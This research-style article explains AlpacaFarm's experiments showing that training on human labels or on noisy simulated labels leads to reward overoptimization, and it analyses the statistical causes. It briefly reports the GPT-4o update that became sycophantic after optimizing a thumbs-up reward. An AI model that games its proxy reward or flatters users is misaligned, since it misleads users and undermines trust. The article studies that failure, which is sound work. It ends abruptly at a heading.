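# AlpacaFarm's finding that noisy simulated annotators reproduce reward overoptimization

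## Reward overoptimization and AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

AlpacaFarm is a simulator for research on training chatbots from human feedback. It uses language models instead of people to compare a chatbot's answers. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found that optimizing a model hard against a learned reward eventually made its answers worse, both when the training labels came from people and when they came from simulated annotators with 25% of labels reversed at random. They did not see this decline over the range they tested when they used consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt.

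Researchers call the decline reward overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, and it limits how far developers can push this kind of training before it makes the model worse.

### Training on pairwise feedback

People can usually say which of two chatbot answers they prefer, even though nobody has a formula for a good answer. Training from pairwise feedback turns many such comparisons into a score that a computer can maximize.

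Dubois and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, on 10,000 instructions with example answers to give it some ability to follow instructions. For each of another 10,000 instructions $x$, they sampled two answers, $y_0$ and $y_1$, from this model. An annotator (a person or a language model) then chose the better answer, and that choice is the label. The labels are assumed to reflect some true reward $R(x,y)$, which nobody observes directly.

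The next step is to fit a proxy reward model, written $\hat R$, that assigns a number to any answer. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links these numbers to the labels:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x) = \frac{\exp \hat R(x,y_1)}{\exp \hat R(x,y_0) + \exp \hat R(x,y_1)}$$

An answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Fitting $\hat R$ means adjusting its parameters to make the collected labels as probable as possible under the formula. The proxy reward model can then score answers that no annotator has seen, without further annotation.

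There are several ways to use those scores. Best-of-$n$ sampling leaves the language model alone: it draws $n$ answers to an instruction and keeps the one that the proxy reward model scores highest. Expert iteration goes a step further and fine-tunes the model on answers picked in this way. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, changes the model's parameters $\theta$ directly so that its answers $y \sim p_\theta$ earn a higher score. Its objective is

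$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat R(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over instructions and over the answers that the model in training gives to them, and $p_{\text{SFT}}$ is the fine-tuned model from which training began. The second term is a penalty for moving away from that model. An answer costs more the more probable it has become relative to where it started, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. Dubois and colleagues settled on $\beta = 0.02$ for training on human labels and 0.002 for training on simulated ones, and noted that suitable values depend on the scale of the proxy reward and on when training stops.

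The average that $\beta$ multiplies is the KL divergence from the starting model. It measures, in units called nats, how far optimization has moved the answers. For best-of-$n$ the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula can be derived by ranking all possible answers by proxy score, from lowest to highest, with $u$ between 0 and 1 as an answer's position in the ranking. For a single random draw, $u$ is uniform. For the best of $n$ draws, it has density $n u^{n-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log(n u^{n-1})$ under that density. The average of $\log u$ there is $-1/n$, which gives a divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$. This is about 5.9 nats for $n = 1024$, the largest value in AlpacaFarm, and about 1.8 for $n = 16$.

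The derivation assumes that each possible answer has a negligible probability, which is sometimes false for language models. If a model always gave the same reply, best-of-1024 would leave its output unchanged, but the formula would still give a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound, although many papers had stated it as the exact value.

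The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so optimizing further with best-of-$n$ soon requires a very large number of samples. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that, in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning began to hurt at around 10 nats. Best-of-$n$ would need about 60,000 samples per instruction to reach that divergence. The same article cautions that "not all nats are equal", since at small distances best-of-$n$ produces more improvement per nat than reinforcement learning does. KL divergence is therefore a poor basis for comparing methods, though it works well for following a single method as $n$ grows.

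The last step is to test whether the answers got better. An evaluator, again a person or a language model, compares the optimized model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. The optimized model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. AlpacaFarm uses 805 evaluation instructions, and its reference model is Davinci003, an OpenAI model about as capable as the ones Dubois and colleagues trained.

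### Goodhart's law and overoptimization

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) trace this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

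Feedback training measures the quality of answers with a proxy reward, which is a fair guide for the kinds of answers that annotators compared. Optimization then favors answers with unusually high scores, and some of those scores are high because of errors in the proxy reward model.

Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while quality by the true standard falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use essentially this definition and call it an extreme form of Goodhart's law. "Extreme" is fair, because a proxy can stop being a useful guide without anything getting worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat a proxy as the sum of the true goal and a discrepancy, and examine what happens to the goal as selection favors ever higher proxy values. In their benign case, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks to zero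 among the selected items, yet the goal keeps rising. In the weak case, the goal stays below some ceiling short of its maximum. Only in the strong case does it sink to its minimum. Overoptimization as AlpacaFarm measures it falls between the weak and strong cases, because the win rate has to decline rather than just flatten, but it need not collapse.

Overoptimization is easy to confuse with overfitting, and the AlpacaFarm conference slides by Dubois and colleagues label the effect "overfitting". Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes the two. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model gets better at earning proxy reward, even on new instructions, but the proxy reward no longer matches what users want. The two are linked in this case, because overfitting a reward model to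 its labels is one way to produce a bad proxy.

This problem affected a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model agree with almost anything a user told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and reinforcement learning optimized that signal until it outweighed the main rewards. The update did well in offline tests, and users in trials preferred it. Some expert testers thought it felt off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

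### The cost of asking people

To see a win rate turn downward, a researcher has to measure it at many levels of optimization, and each level needs new judgments because it produces different answers. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $3,000 once to label the training pairs, plus $242 for each model they evaluated. At that price, a best-of-$n$ curve with eleven points, one at each doubling from 1 to 1,024, costs about $2,700. Any change to the method requires another curve. The labels also take days to weeks to arrive.

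In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wrote that others had often seen overoptimization but not carefully measured it because human labels were expensive. They used a fixed reward model in place of human labelers. Demand for labels has grown since then. The largest training set used by Aouad and colleagues has 300,000 comparisons, which would cost about $90,000 at the price AlpacaFarm gives for human annotation, $300 per thousand.

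AlpacaFarm replaces human annotators with prompted language models, which cost $12 per thousand comparisons. The saving is useful only if methods behave in the simulator as they do with human labels, and that depends on what kinds of errors the simulated annotators make as well as how often they make them.

### How AlpacaFarm builds its annotators

The simulator has 13 annotators, each a prompt paired with an OpenAI model. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003. The prompts differ in layout, number of worked examples and how many comparisons they present at once. Two of the GPT-4 prompts explicitly favour a certain length, one long answers and the other short. All 13 annotators sample at temperature 1.0, so the same annotator can give different verdicts on the same pair. Dubois and colleagues also shuffled the order of the two answers because they found that the models tended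 to favour whichever came first.

These 13 annotators, unchanged, form the noise-free pool. The noisy pool, which supplies the training labels, uses the same 13 but gives each label a 25% chance of being reversed, regardless of the answers being compared. The researchers did this by replacing a random half of the labels with random choices. A random choice matches the original label half the time, so a quarter of all labels end up reversed. This also halves the cost, to $6 per thousand labels, because the random labels don't require querying a language model. The practice continues in *PORT* (2026), which uses AlpacaFarm data with 30% of labels flipped to test a training method meant to withstand bad labels.

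AlpacaFarm uses the noise-free pool for evaluation. Flipping a quarter of the verdicts would turn a true win rate of $w$ into $0.25 + 0.5w$, which moves every win rate toward 50% without changing the order of the models, so the only effect would be a need for more comparisons. Four of the pool's 13 judges run on Davinci003, which is also the reference model, and Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators favour answers from their own underlying model. This bias could lower every win rate somewhat, but it is harder to see how it would produce a curve that rises and then falls.

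The comparison case is the single GPT-4 annotator. It uses one GPT-4 prompt from the pool at temperature 0, which removes sampling randomness.

### Agreement and inconsistency

Dubois and colleagues tested whether simulated annotators agree with people, using the majority vote of three human annotators on each pair of answers as the standard. The noise-free pool of simulated annotators agreed with that vote 65% of the time, and a fourth person, held out from the vote, agreed 66% of the time. One prompt used alone agreed 68% of the time. The simulated annotators also shared some human preferences. People preferred the longer answer in 62% of comparisons, and the simulated annotators did so in 64%. People preferred answers containing lists 69% of the time, and the simulated annotators 63%.

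Agreement alone gives little reason to use 13 prompts, and even less to add random noise to their labels, since flipping a quarter of the labels lowers 65% agreement to 57.5%. But agreement doesn't measure how much an annotator varies. AlpacaFarm measures this with annotator variance, the rate at which one label disagrees with the majority of three others from the same source. An annotator that labels a given pair the same way every time scores 0, and one that labels at random scores 0.5.

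| Source of labels | How it produces a label | Annotator variance |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | One of 16 screened crowdworkers chooses | 0.35 |
| Single GPT-4 annotator | One prompt, temperature 0 | 0.10 |
| Noise-free pool | One of 13 prompts, temperature 1.0 | 0.26 |
| Noisy pool | Noise-free pool with 25% of labels flipped | 0.43 |

For human annotators, agreement and variance measure the same thing, because both compare a label with the human majority. Agreement of 66% means 34% disagreement, or a variance of about 0.35. For a language model, agreement is still measured against the human majority, but variance is measured against the majority of the model's own labels. The single GPT-4 annotator contradicts itself on about one comparison in ten but departs from the human majority on roughly a third, so it would repeat most of its disagreements with people if asked again. A simulator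 can therefore agree with people at a high rate without being as inconsistent as they are.

Random flipping affects almost only the second property. It makes individual labels less reliable, but a large enough majority vote gives the same result with or without the noise. Dubois and colleagues checked this by comparing majority votes from four simulated labels and four human labels. The mismatch was 0.38 for the noise-free pool and 0.35 for the noisy pool, so flipping had not made the pool's underlying preferences less like people's.

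AlpacaFarm describes the resulting variance as close to the human level, which is a little generous, since the noise-free pool is 0.09 below the human figure and the noisy pool is 0.08 above it. A rough calculation suggests that label flipping alone could produce nearly all of the human-level variance. If an annotator is otherwise perfectly consistent and 25% of its labels are flipped, the majority of three labels is wrong about 16% of the time, and a fourth label disagrees with that majority about 33% of the time, close to the human 0.35.

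However, simulated noise can match the total variance in human choices without being distributed across pairs in the same way. Random noise affects easy pairs as often as hard ones, whereas people presumably waver most when two answers are close. The crowdworkers marked about 18% of their choices as only slight preferences, a distinction that Dubois and colleagues dropped before training. A variance of 0.35 could come from occasional errors on every pair or from nearly random choices on some of them, and a reward model would be trained on different errors in each case.

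## The experiment with human, noisy and consistent feedback

The noisy pool is roughly as inconsistent as people are, but training on its labels might not go wrong in the same way. To test this, Dubois and colleagues ran the same training pipeline separately with labels from crowdworkers, the noisy pool and the single GPT-4 annotator. In each case they checked whether further optimization eventually made the answers worse.

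### Design

Every run began with the same fine-tuned LLaMA 7B model and 10,000 labelled pairs of its answers. The researchers fitted a proxy reward model to the labels, then optimized against it with PPO, best-of-$n$ and one round of expert iteration.

Optimizing harder meant training for more steps with PPO and raising $n$ with best-of-$n$ and expert iteration. Each PPO step used 512 new answers, and a full run had 390 steps. With human labels, the researchers measured PPO after 40, 80 and 200 steps, and the other two methods at $n$ = 4, 16 and 128. With the noisy pool, whose judgments were much cheaper, they tested best-of-$n$ up to $n$ = 1,024.

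At each setting, they recorded the average proxy reward on the evaluation instructions and the win rate against Davinci003. Each proxy reward model has its own scale, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared across conditions.

| Source of training labels | Evaluator | PPO | Best-of-$n$ | Expert iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Crowdworkers | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | Levels off |
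| Noisy pool | Noise-free pool | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | Levels off |
| Single GPT-4 annotator | Single GPT-4 annotator | Keeps rising | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |

### Results in the three conditions

With human labels and human evaluators, the starting model had a win rate of 44.3%. PPO raised this to 55.1%, best-of-$n$ to 50.7% and expert iteration to 45.7%. PPO did best after 40 to 80 steps, early in the full run, and best-of-$n$ did best at around $n = 16$. Beyond those points, the proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell. Expert iteration showed no such decline, possibly because it didn't push the proxy reward high enough.

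The noisy pool produced the same pattern at lower win rates. In comparisons judged by the noise-free pool, the starting model won 36.7%, PPO 46.8%, best-of-$n$ 45.0% and expert iteration 41.9%.

Dubois and colleagues plot the declines but don't give win rates for them in the text or tables, which makes their size hard to state. With 805 comparisons, one standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so a small dip between two neighbouring settings could be chance. The human curves also have only three settings per method. The case for a real decline is stronger because win rates fell for two quite different methods, both with human feedback and in the simulator.

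The paper also reports the human result for best-of-$n$ inconsistently. The main results table labels the 50.7% win rate as best-of-1024, while a later table gives 51% for best-of-16. If both labels were right, the human win rate would be almost the same at $n = 16$ and $n = 1024$, which would contradict the reported decline. The label of 16 is more likely to be correct, since the human curve stops at $n = 128$ and the researchers put the best $n$ at about 16.

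With the single GPT-4 annotator, the win rates of all three methods kept rising, and best-of-1024 came out well ahead of PPO, the method people ranked first. Someone who relied on this simulator would therefore choose the wrong method and generate 1,024 answers to every instruction when about 16 would have been better. The paper reports no overoptimization in this condition. Dubois and colleagues are slightly more cautious in their conference slides, which report "little to no overfitting" for GPT-4 labels and "severe overfitting" for human ones.

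### Pooling and label flipping

Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on four sets of labels to separate the effect of pooling annotators from the effect of flipping labels. The labels came from either the GPT-4 annotator or the noise-free pool, each with and without 25% flipping. They then ran best-of-$n$ against each reward model, up to $n = 1024$.

The win rate did not decline with either set of unflipped labels. It kept rising with the noise-free pool, even though that pool's 13 annotators disagree with one another far more than the single GPT-4 annotator disagrees with itself. Flipping labels produced most of the decline, which was strongest with the noisy pool, where labels are flipped and annotators also differ. The researchers write that the decline "also seems present" with flipped GPT-4 labels alone.

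AlpacaFarm also varied the flip rate, trying 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. Overoptimization grew roughly in step with the rate, and 25% was the lowest rate that produced it. The paper chose 25% for that reason, not from an estimate of how often people make mistakes. The downturn in the best-of-$n$ curve was therefore built into the simulator and can't count as a successful prediction. The PPO curve is somewhat better evidence, because it also turned down even though the sweep used only best-of-$n$.

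A rough calculation suggests that the choice of flip rate matters a good deal. Suppose that a label from the noise-free pool matches the pool's usual verdict 80% of the time on every pair. The annotator variance is then 0.26, and flipping 25% of the labels raises it to 0.43. Both figures match what Dubois and colleagues measured. Flipping 17.5% gives a variance of about 0.39, which is above the human figure of 0.35, yet that rate produced no downturn.

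If the sweep used the pool's labels, annotators at least as inconsistent as people did not lead to overoptimization over the tested range, so something besides the total amount of inconsistency must help explain why human labels did. It could be how human disagreement is spread across easy and hard pairs, or errors that many people share. This is consistent with Dubois and colleagues' hypothesis that variability accounts for only part of the human result.

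### The transfer test

AlpacaFarm's main purpose is to help researchers choose a method before they train on human labels, but a developer might want to skip the human labels and use a model trained in the simulator. Dubois and colleagues tested this option by asking people to evaluate two such models, one trained with PPO on the noisy pool for 40 steps and the other on the single GPT-4 annotator for 30 steps.

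| Model | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| Best-of-16 on human labels | 51% |
| PPO on single GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO on the noisy pool | 43% |

PPO on the noisy pool produced no clear improvement in human evaluation, where its one-point difference from the starting model was well within the margin of error. Training on GPT-4 labels gained about six points, a little over half as much as training on human labels.

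Dubois and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. A faithful simulator has to reproduce the difficulties of learning from people, including labels that lead to a poor reward model. Researchers need those difficulties to find out which method will cope best with human labels. The noisy pool did well for this purpose, as its ranking of the methods and models compared had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, or 0.94 without the models the team hadn't trained. A developer who wants a good model straight away has no use for the added errors and should take the most consistent labels available.

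The advice is sensible, but the test doesn't show how much of the seven-point gap between the simulated models comes from flipping. The noisy pool also includes ChatGPT and Davinci003, which are weaker annotators than GPT-4, and the two PPO runs differ in length. A human evaluation of PPO trained on the noise-free pool would have helped separate these causes.

### When the annotator is also the evaluator

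In the GPT-4 condition, the same annotator supplies the labels and judges the results. The rising curve therefore shows that optimization kept improving the answers by GPT-4's judgment, but people might not have agreed.

This matters because the single GPT-4 annotator mostly disagrees with people in the same ways each time. If it overrates some kind of answer, the reward model learns to overrate it too, and optimization produces more of it. The GPT-4 evaluator then rates those answers highly, while a human evaluator might see the answers getting worse during the same run.

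As judged by the noise-free pool, PPO training on the noisy pool's feedback raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. Human evaluators saw no gain in the model used in the transfer test, which the researchers describe as their best PPO model from the simulator. A win rate can therefore rise in the simulator while staying flat among people, even before the simulated win rate starts to fall.

For GPT-4 labels, people evaluated only the model trained for 30 steps. This evaluation shows that a short run helped, but Dubois and colleagues don't report how people judged longer runs or best-of-$n$ at large $n$. Their data therefore don't show whether consistent GPT-4 labels prevent overoptimization by human standards.

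Two of their conclusions survive this objection. One is that a simulator built on a single GPT-4 prompt would mislead researchers. Using the same prompt throughout makes sense for testing this, because a researcher working in such a simulator would see exactly those curves. The other is that label flipping can cause a downturn. In the ablation, GPT-4 evaluated models trained on its flipped and unflipped labels, and the noise-free pool likewise evaluated both versions of the pool. The evaluator stayed the same while the flipping changed, so a lenient evaluator can't explain the difference.

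### Similar curves, different answers

Models that are changing in different ways can produce win-rate curves with the same shape. Comparing the lengths of their answers is one way to check for this. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters, and every method made them longer.

| Method and setting | Human labels (characters) | Noisy pool (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 479 | 483 |
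| Best-of-16 | 565 | 571 |
| Best-of-128 | 680 | 705 |
| PPO, 20 steps | not listed | 638 |
| PPO, 40 steps | 683 | not listed |
| PPO, 80 steps | 624 | 863 |
| PPO, 200 steps | 496 | not listed |

With best-of-$n$, answer lengths under human and noisy simulated feedback are close at every setting. They are about as close with expert iteration, where answers at $n = 128$ are 525 characters long with human labels and 528 with the noisy pool. These figures support the simulator, although both conditions select from the same starting model's answers, which limits how much the lengths can differ.

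PPO has no such limit, and its answer lengths differ between the two conditions. With human labels, answers shrank from 683 characters at step 40 to 496 at step 200. With the noisy pool, they grew from 638 characters at step 20 to 863 at step 80. The published figures for the noisy pool stop there, so its answers may have become shorter later.

A drop in the human win rate might therefore be partly because answers became too short for people who tend to prefer long ones, while the drop in the simulator might be because answers became bloated. The lengths alone can't establish either explanation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) treats noisy annotation and a reward model's reliance on surface features such as length as interacting causes of overoptimization, and both could have contributed here.

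Longer answers also weren't reliably better informed. Asked who made Berlin, the PPO model trained on the noisy pool gave an invented history in which "Tubal and Jabal tribes" arrived around 2300 BC and the Romans later renamed the city "Berlinium". The model trained on human labels gave a less fanciful account but wrongly called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor. Dubois and colleagues say it isn't clear that any of their training improved factual accuracy.

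### Limits and later evidence

Dubois and colleagues started all of their models from LLaMA 7B and used fairly simple instructions with no follow-up turns. The human labels came from a small group of crowdworkers. The researchers selected 16 and dropped one during the project, though their discussion of limitations gives the number as 13. They chose workers whose labels on a qualification test agreed with the researchers' own. A different group might be more or less consistent, and a flip rate other than 25% might imitate it best.

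Settings also don't carry over directly from the simulator to human labels. For instance, PPO's KL coefficient was ten times higher for human labels than for simulated ones. The proxy rewards have different scales, so the penalty wasn't necessarily ten times stronger, but a researcher still can't find the right coefficient in AlpacaFarm and reuse it with human labels. The exact step at which to stop PPO may not carry over either.

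No published study appears to have repeated the three-condition comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. *PORT* uses noisy AlpacaFarm labels, but its methods train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so there is no proxy reward curve to compare with a win rate.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports a human evaluation of ordinary PPO. People found the model better after 79 steps and much worse after 158, while its proxy reward rose throughout. This agrees with AlpacaFarm's result with human feedback, but it doesn't show whether noisy labels caused the decline. In a separate test in the same paper, every method compared scored lower when 15% label noise was added to the reward model's training data.

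The closest match to the noise ablation comes from Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*. Using Llama-3.2-3B, they trained one proxy reward model on labels without added noise and another with 30% of labels flipped at random. They then ran PPO against each, and a fixed reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored the answers in place of people. The score kept improving with the unflipped labels but fell late in training with the flipped ones. The final win rates were 74.3% with the unflipped labels and 48.7% with the flipped ones.

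Zhang and colleagues reproduced the effect of label flipping in a newer model and with PPO, whereas AlpacaFarm's own ablation used only best-of-$n$. They did not compare human annotators with GPT-4 annotators or have humans evaluate the decline. The model trained against the noisy reward also moved further from its starting point in KL divergence, so at any given training step the models differed in how far optimization had moved them as well as in the quality of their labels.

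## How random label errors could cause overoptimization

Dubois and colleagues call label flipping unbiased because the answer that annotators usually prefer still gets most of the labels. Yet in their ablation, flipping caused overoptimization in best-of-$n$. Any explanation has to involve what a reward model learns from a limited number of noisy labels and how optimization acts on the model's mistakes.

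### The effect on preferences

Suppose that annotators choose answer A over answer B with probability $p$, and that each label then flips with probability $\varepsilon$. A label favors A if the annotator chose A and the label didn't flip, or if the annotator chose B and it did. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, write the resulting probability as

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

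Randomly flipping 25% of labels halves the margin by which the better answer is preferred. A preference probability of $p$ becomes $0.25 + 0.5p$, so 0.9 becomes 0.70 and 0.6 becomes 0.55.

The Bradley–Terry formula no longer fits these probabilities exactly. If answer A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the formula predicts that A beats C about 99% of the time, because the score gaps add up. After flipping, the three figures are 70%, 70% and 74%. But scores that give 70% for each of the first two pairs imply 84% for A against C, so no set of scores matches all three figures, and the fitted scores must be a compromise. With enough labels they would still rank A, B and C correctly, so the misfit matters less than the information that flipping destroys.

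### Lost information

Fisher information measures how precisely a set of labels determines an unknown quantity, in this case the score gap between two answers. The more information the labels carry, the smaller the variance of the best possible estimate. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an unflipped label carries information $p(1-p)$. Flipping halves the rate at which the label probability responds to the score gap, which alone cuts the information to a quarter. It also moves the probability toward one half, where chance variation is greatest. With $\tilde p = 0.25 + 0.5p$, the share of information that survives is

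$$\frac{0.25\,p(1-p)}{\tilde p\,(1-\tilde p)}$$

| Preference before flipping | After flipping | Information left | Unflipped labels equivalent to 10,000 flipped ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 2,500 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 20% | 2,000 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 11% | 1,100 |

These figures are upper limits, because they assume a fitting method that allows for the flipping. Ordinary Bradley–Terry fitting doesn't.

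On this account, noise acts like a shortage of data. It leaves errors in the proxy reward model, and optimization then selects answers that score well because of those errors. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that more training comparisons lead to less overoptimization. If the account is right, 2,500 unflipped labels should produce roughly the same downturn as AlpacaFarm's 10,000 labels with random flips. AlpacaFarm's noise ablation didn't test this, because it varied the flip rate and the annotators but not the number of labels.

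Flipped labels may be worse than missing ones because they push the reward model in the wrong direction rather than just leaving it uncertain. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reward models tend to memorize wrong labels, and optimizing against these models amplifies the errors.

### Why independent errors aren't enough

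Errors in the proxy don't automatically make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues analyze a simple case in which the proxy is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, with both normally distributed. Among answers with proxy score $s$, the average true reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)$$

Answers with high proxy scores are partly good and partly lucky, so their true reward tends to be lower than their scores suggest. This effect is called regressional Goodhart. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true reward, each extra point of proxy score brings an average gain of 0.8 points of true reward. Losing three quarters of the information would make the noise variance about four times as large, and the gain would drop to 0.5 points, though it can never become negative.

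Even if the noise varied as much as the true reward, more sampling would keep helping. The average best-of-16 answer would have a true reward about 1.25 standard deviations above that of a random answer, and the average best-of-1,024 answer would be about 2.3 above. Flipping labels at random would flatten the curve, but AlpacaFarm's curve turned down.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Occasional enormous errors in the proxy can cause a downturn. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a very high score is much more likely to come from one huge error than from high quality plus a moderate error.

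*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that when independent errors have much heavier tails than the true reward, the average true reward returns to where it started as selection favors ever higher proxy scores. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and the true reward has no ceiling, the average true reward rises without limit.

PPO's KL penalty gives little protection against heavy-tailed errors in the proxy reward. Suppose the proxy overrates one in every 1,000 of a model's replies by 1,000 points. This raises the model's average proxy reward by about one point, even though the other 999 replies are unchanged. Kwa and colleagues showed that such a model can achieve any proxy reward while its KL divergence from the starting model shrinks toward zero.

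Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 passages written by Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for random text. Starling's scores for random text were harder to classify. A direct search for text that Starling scored too highly found nothing extreme enough to exploit without a large change to the policy. These results make heavy tails an unlikely explanation, though they didn't compare reward models trained with and without flipped labels.

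### Errors tied to an answer's features

The true reward can also fall if errors are larger for some kinds of answers than for others, even when the errors are neither biased nor heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact except for middling answers, with quality between −1 and 1. For those, its errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2.

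In this example, answers that score above 1 have an average quality of about 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only 0.34. Excellent answers are so rare that most of these very high scores go to middling answers with lucky errors. As the score threshold rises further, average quality approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because extreme scores come most often from the best of the middling answers. The fall from 0.74 to 0.34 is still enough to show overoptimization.

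Random label errors could become errors of this kind because a reward model doesn't keep a separate score for each answer. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a simple reward model multiplies an answer's features by learned weights and adds up the results. Fitting the weights is then logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two answers in each comparison.

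LLaMA 7B's representation has 4,096 features, so 10,000 labels provide about 2.4 per weight. With 25% of the labels flipped, they carry less information than one unflipped label per weight would. This ratio is only a rough guide, since features overlap and training also adjusts the model's other layers. Still, a chance run of flipped labels can leave a weight too high, and the reward model will then overrate every answer with that feature.

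Such an error does little harm while answers resemble the training pairs. Optimization makes it more harmful by favoring answers with more and more of the overrated feature. Gao and colleagues call failures outside the training range extremal Goodhart, and expect them to cause most of the decline in their own experiments. In their example, a proxy learns from ordinary answers that longer is better and keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

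A simple model shows how label noise could affect the timing. Suppose that optimization moves answers a distance $d$ in the direction the proxy favors, and that the true reward changes by

$$\rho d - c d^2$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward, and $c$ is the penalty for moving into unfamiliar territory. The true reward peaks at $d = \rho/(2c)$. The two noise levels used earlier give correlations of 0.89 and 0.71, so with the noisier proxy, the true reward peaks about 21% sooner and about 38% lower. In this model, flipping labels makes the downturn come sooner, but unflipped labels would also produce one if optimization went far enough.

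### Whether human-sized error is sufficient

If random error explains the downturn in the human condition, people must make enough of it. AlpacaFarm's variance measure allows a rough check. Let $q$ be the probability that a label departs from the usual verdict on its pair. The majority of three labels is then wrong with probability $m = 3q^2 - 2q^3$, and a fourth label disagrees with that majority with probability

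$$q(1-m) + m(1-q)$$

The human variance of 0.35 corresponds to an error rate of about 27%. Flipping only 11% of the noise-free pool's labels would raise its error rate from 20% to that level. AlpacaFarm's sweep showed no downturn even with 17.5% flipped, so random error at the human rate may be too small to explain the human result by itself.

The calculation assumes that all pairs are equally hard. The same human variance would appear if people tossed a coin on 70% of pairs and agreed perfectly on the other 30%. Those coin tosses might do less damage than flipped labels, because evenly split labels on equally good answers fit the Bradley–Terry formula, whereas a flipped label on a clear pair is misleading. If so, random errors that fall mostly on close pairs would be an even weaker explanation for the human downturn.

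Estimates from other datasets don't show how much error is typical. Pan and colleagues used an automatic tool to look for suspicious labels in five preference datasets, and it flagged between 1.4% and 48% of the labels in each. If 48% of binary labels were wrong, they would be barely better than coin tosses. The highest figures probably include many labels that the tool failed to predict.

### Errors that don't average out

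Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random mistakes but doesn't remove a preference that annotators share. In AlpacaFarm, people and simulated annotators both preferred long answers and lists. These preferences aren't necessarily mistakes, since a longer answer may be more informative. They become a problem when a reward model scores answers higher for length itself.

Flipping weakens the simulated annotators' preference for length as much as any other, from 64% to 57%. But nearly every pair provides evidence about length. With 10,000 labels, 57% is still about 14 standard errors from an even split, so a reward model should easily learn the preference. If a feature distinguishes the answers in only 100 pairs, as a particular kind of factual mistake might, a 64% preference is 2.8 standard errors from even before flipping and only 1.4 afterward. Uniform noise could therefore make a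 reward model rely more on common surface features, because it obscures the rarer signs of quality first.

Human inconsistency can also be systematic. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of human feedback and found that inconsistency pushed ratings in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random error would be unlikely to shift averages this much, although judging harm is a different task from choosing the more helpful of two answers.

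Ghafouri and colleagues also describe a kind of disagreement that asking the same annotator again can't reveal. Two annotators can each be consistent and still disagree if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. AlpacaFarm measures human variance by comparing different people, so its measure includes these differences along with carelessness and indecision.

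### Whether human errors depend on the pair

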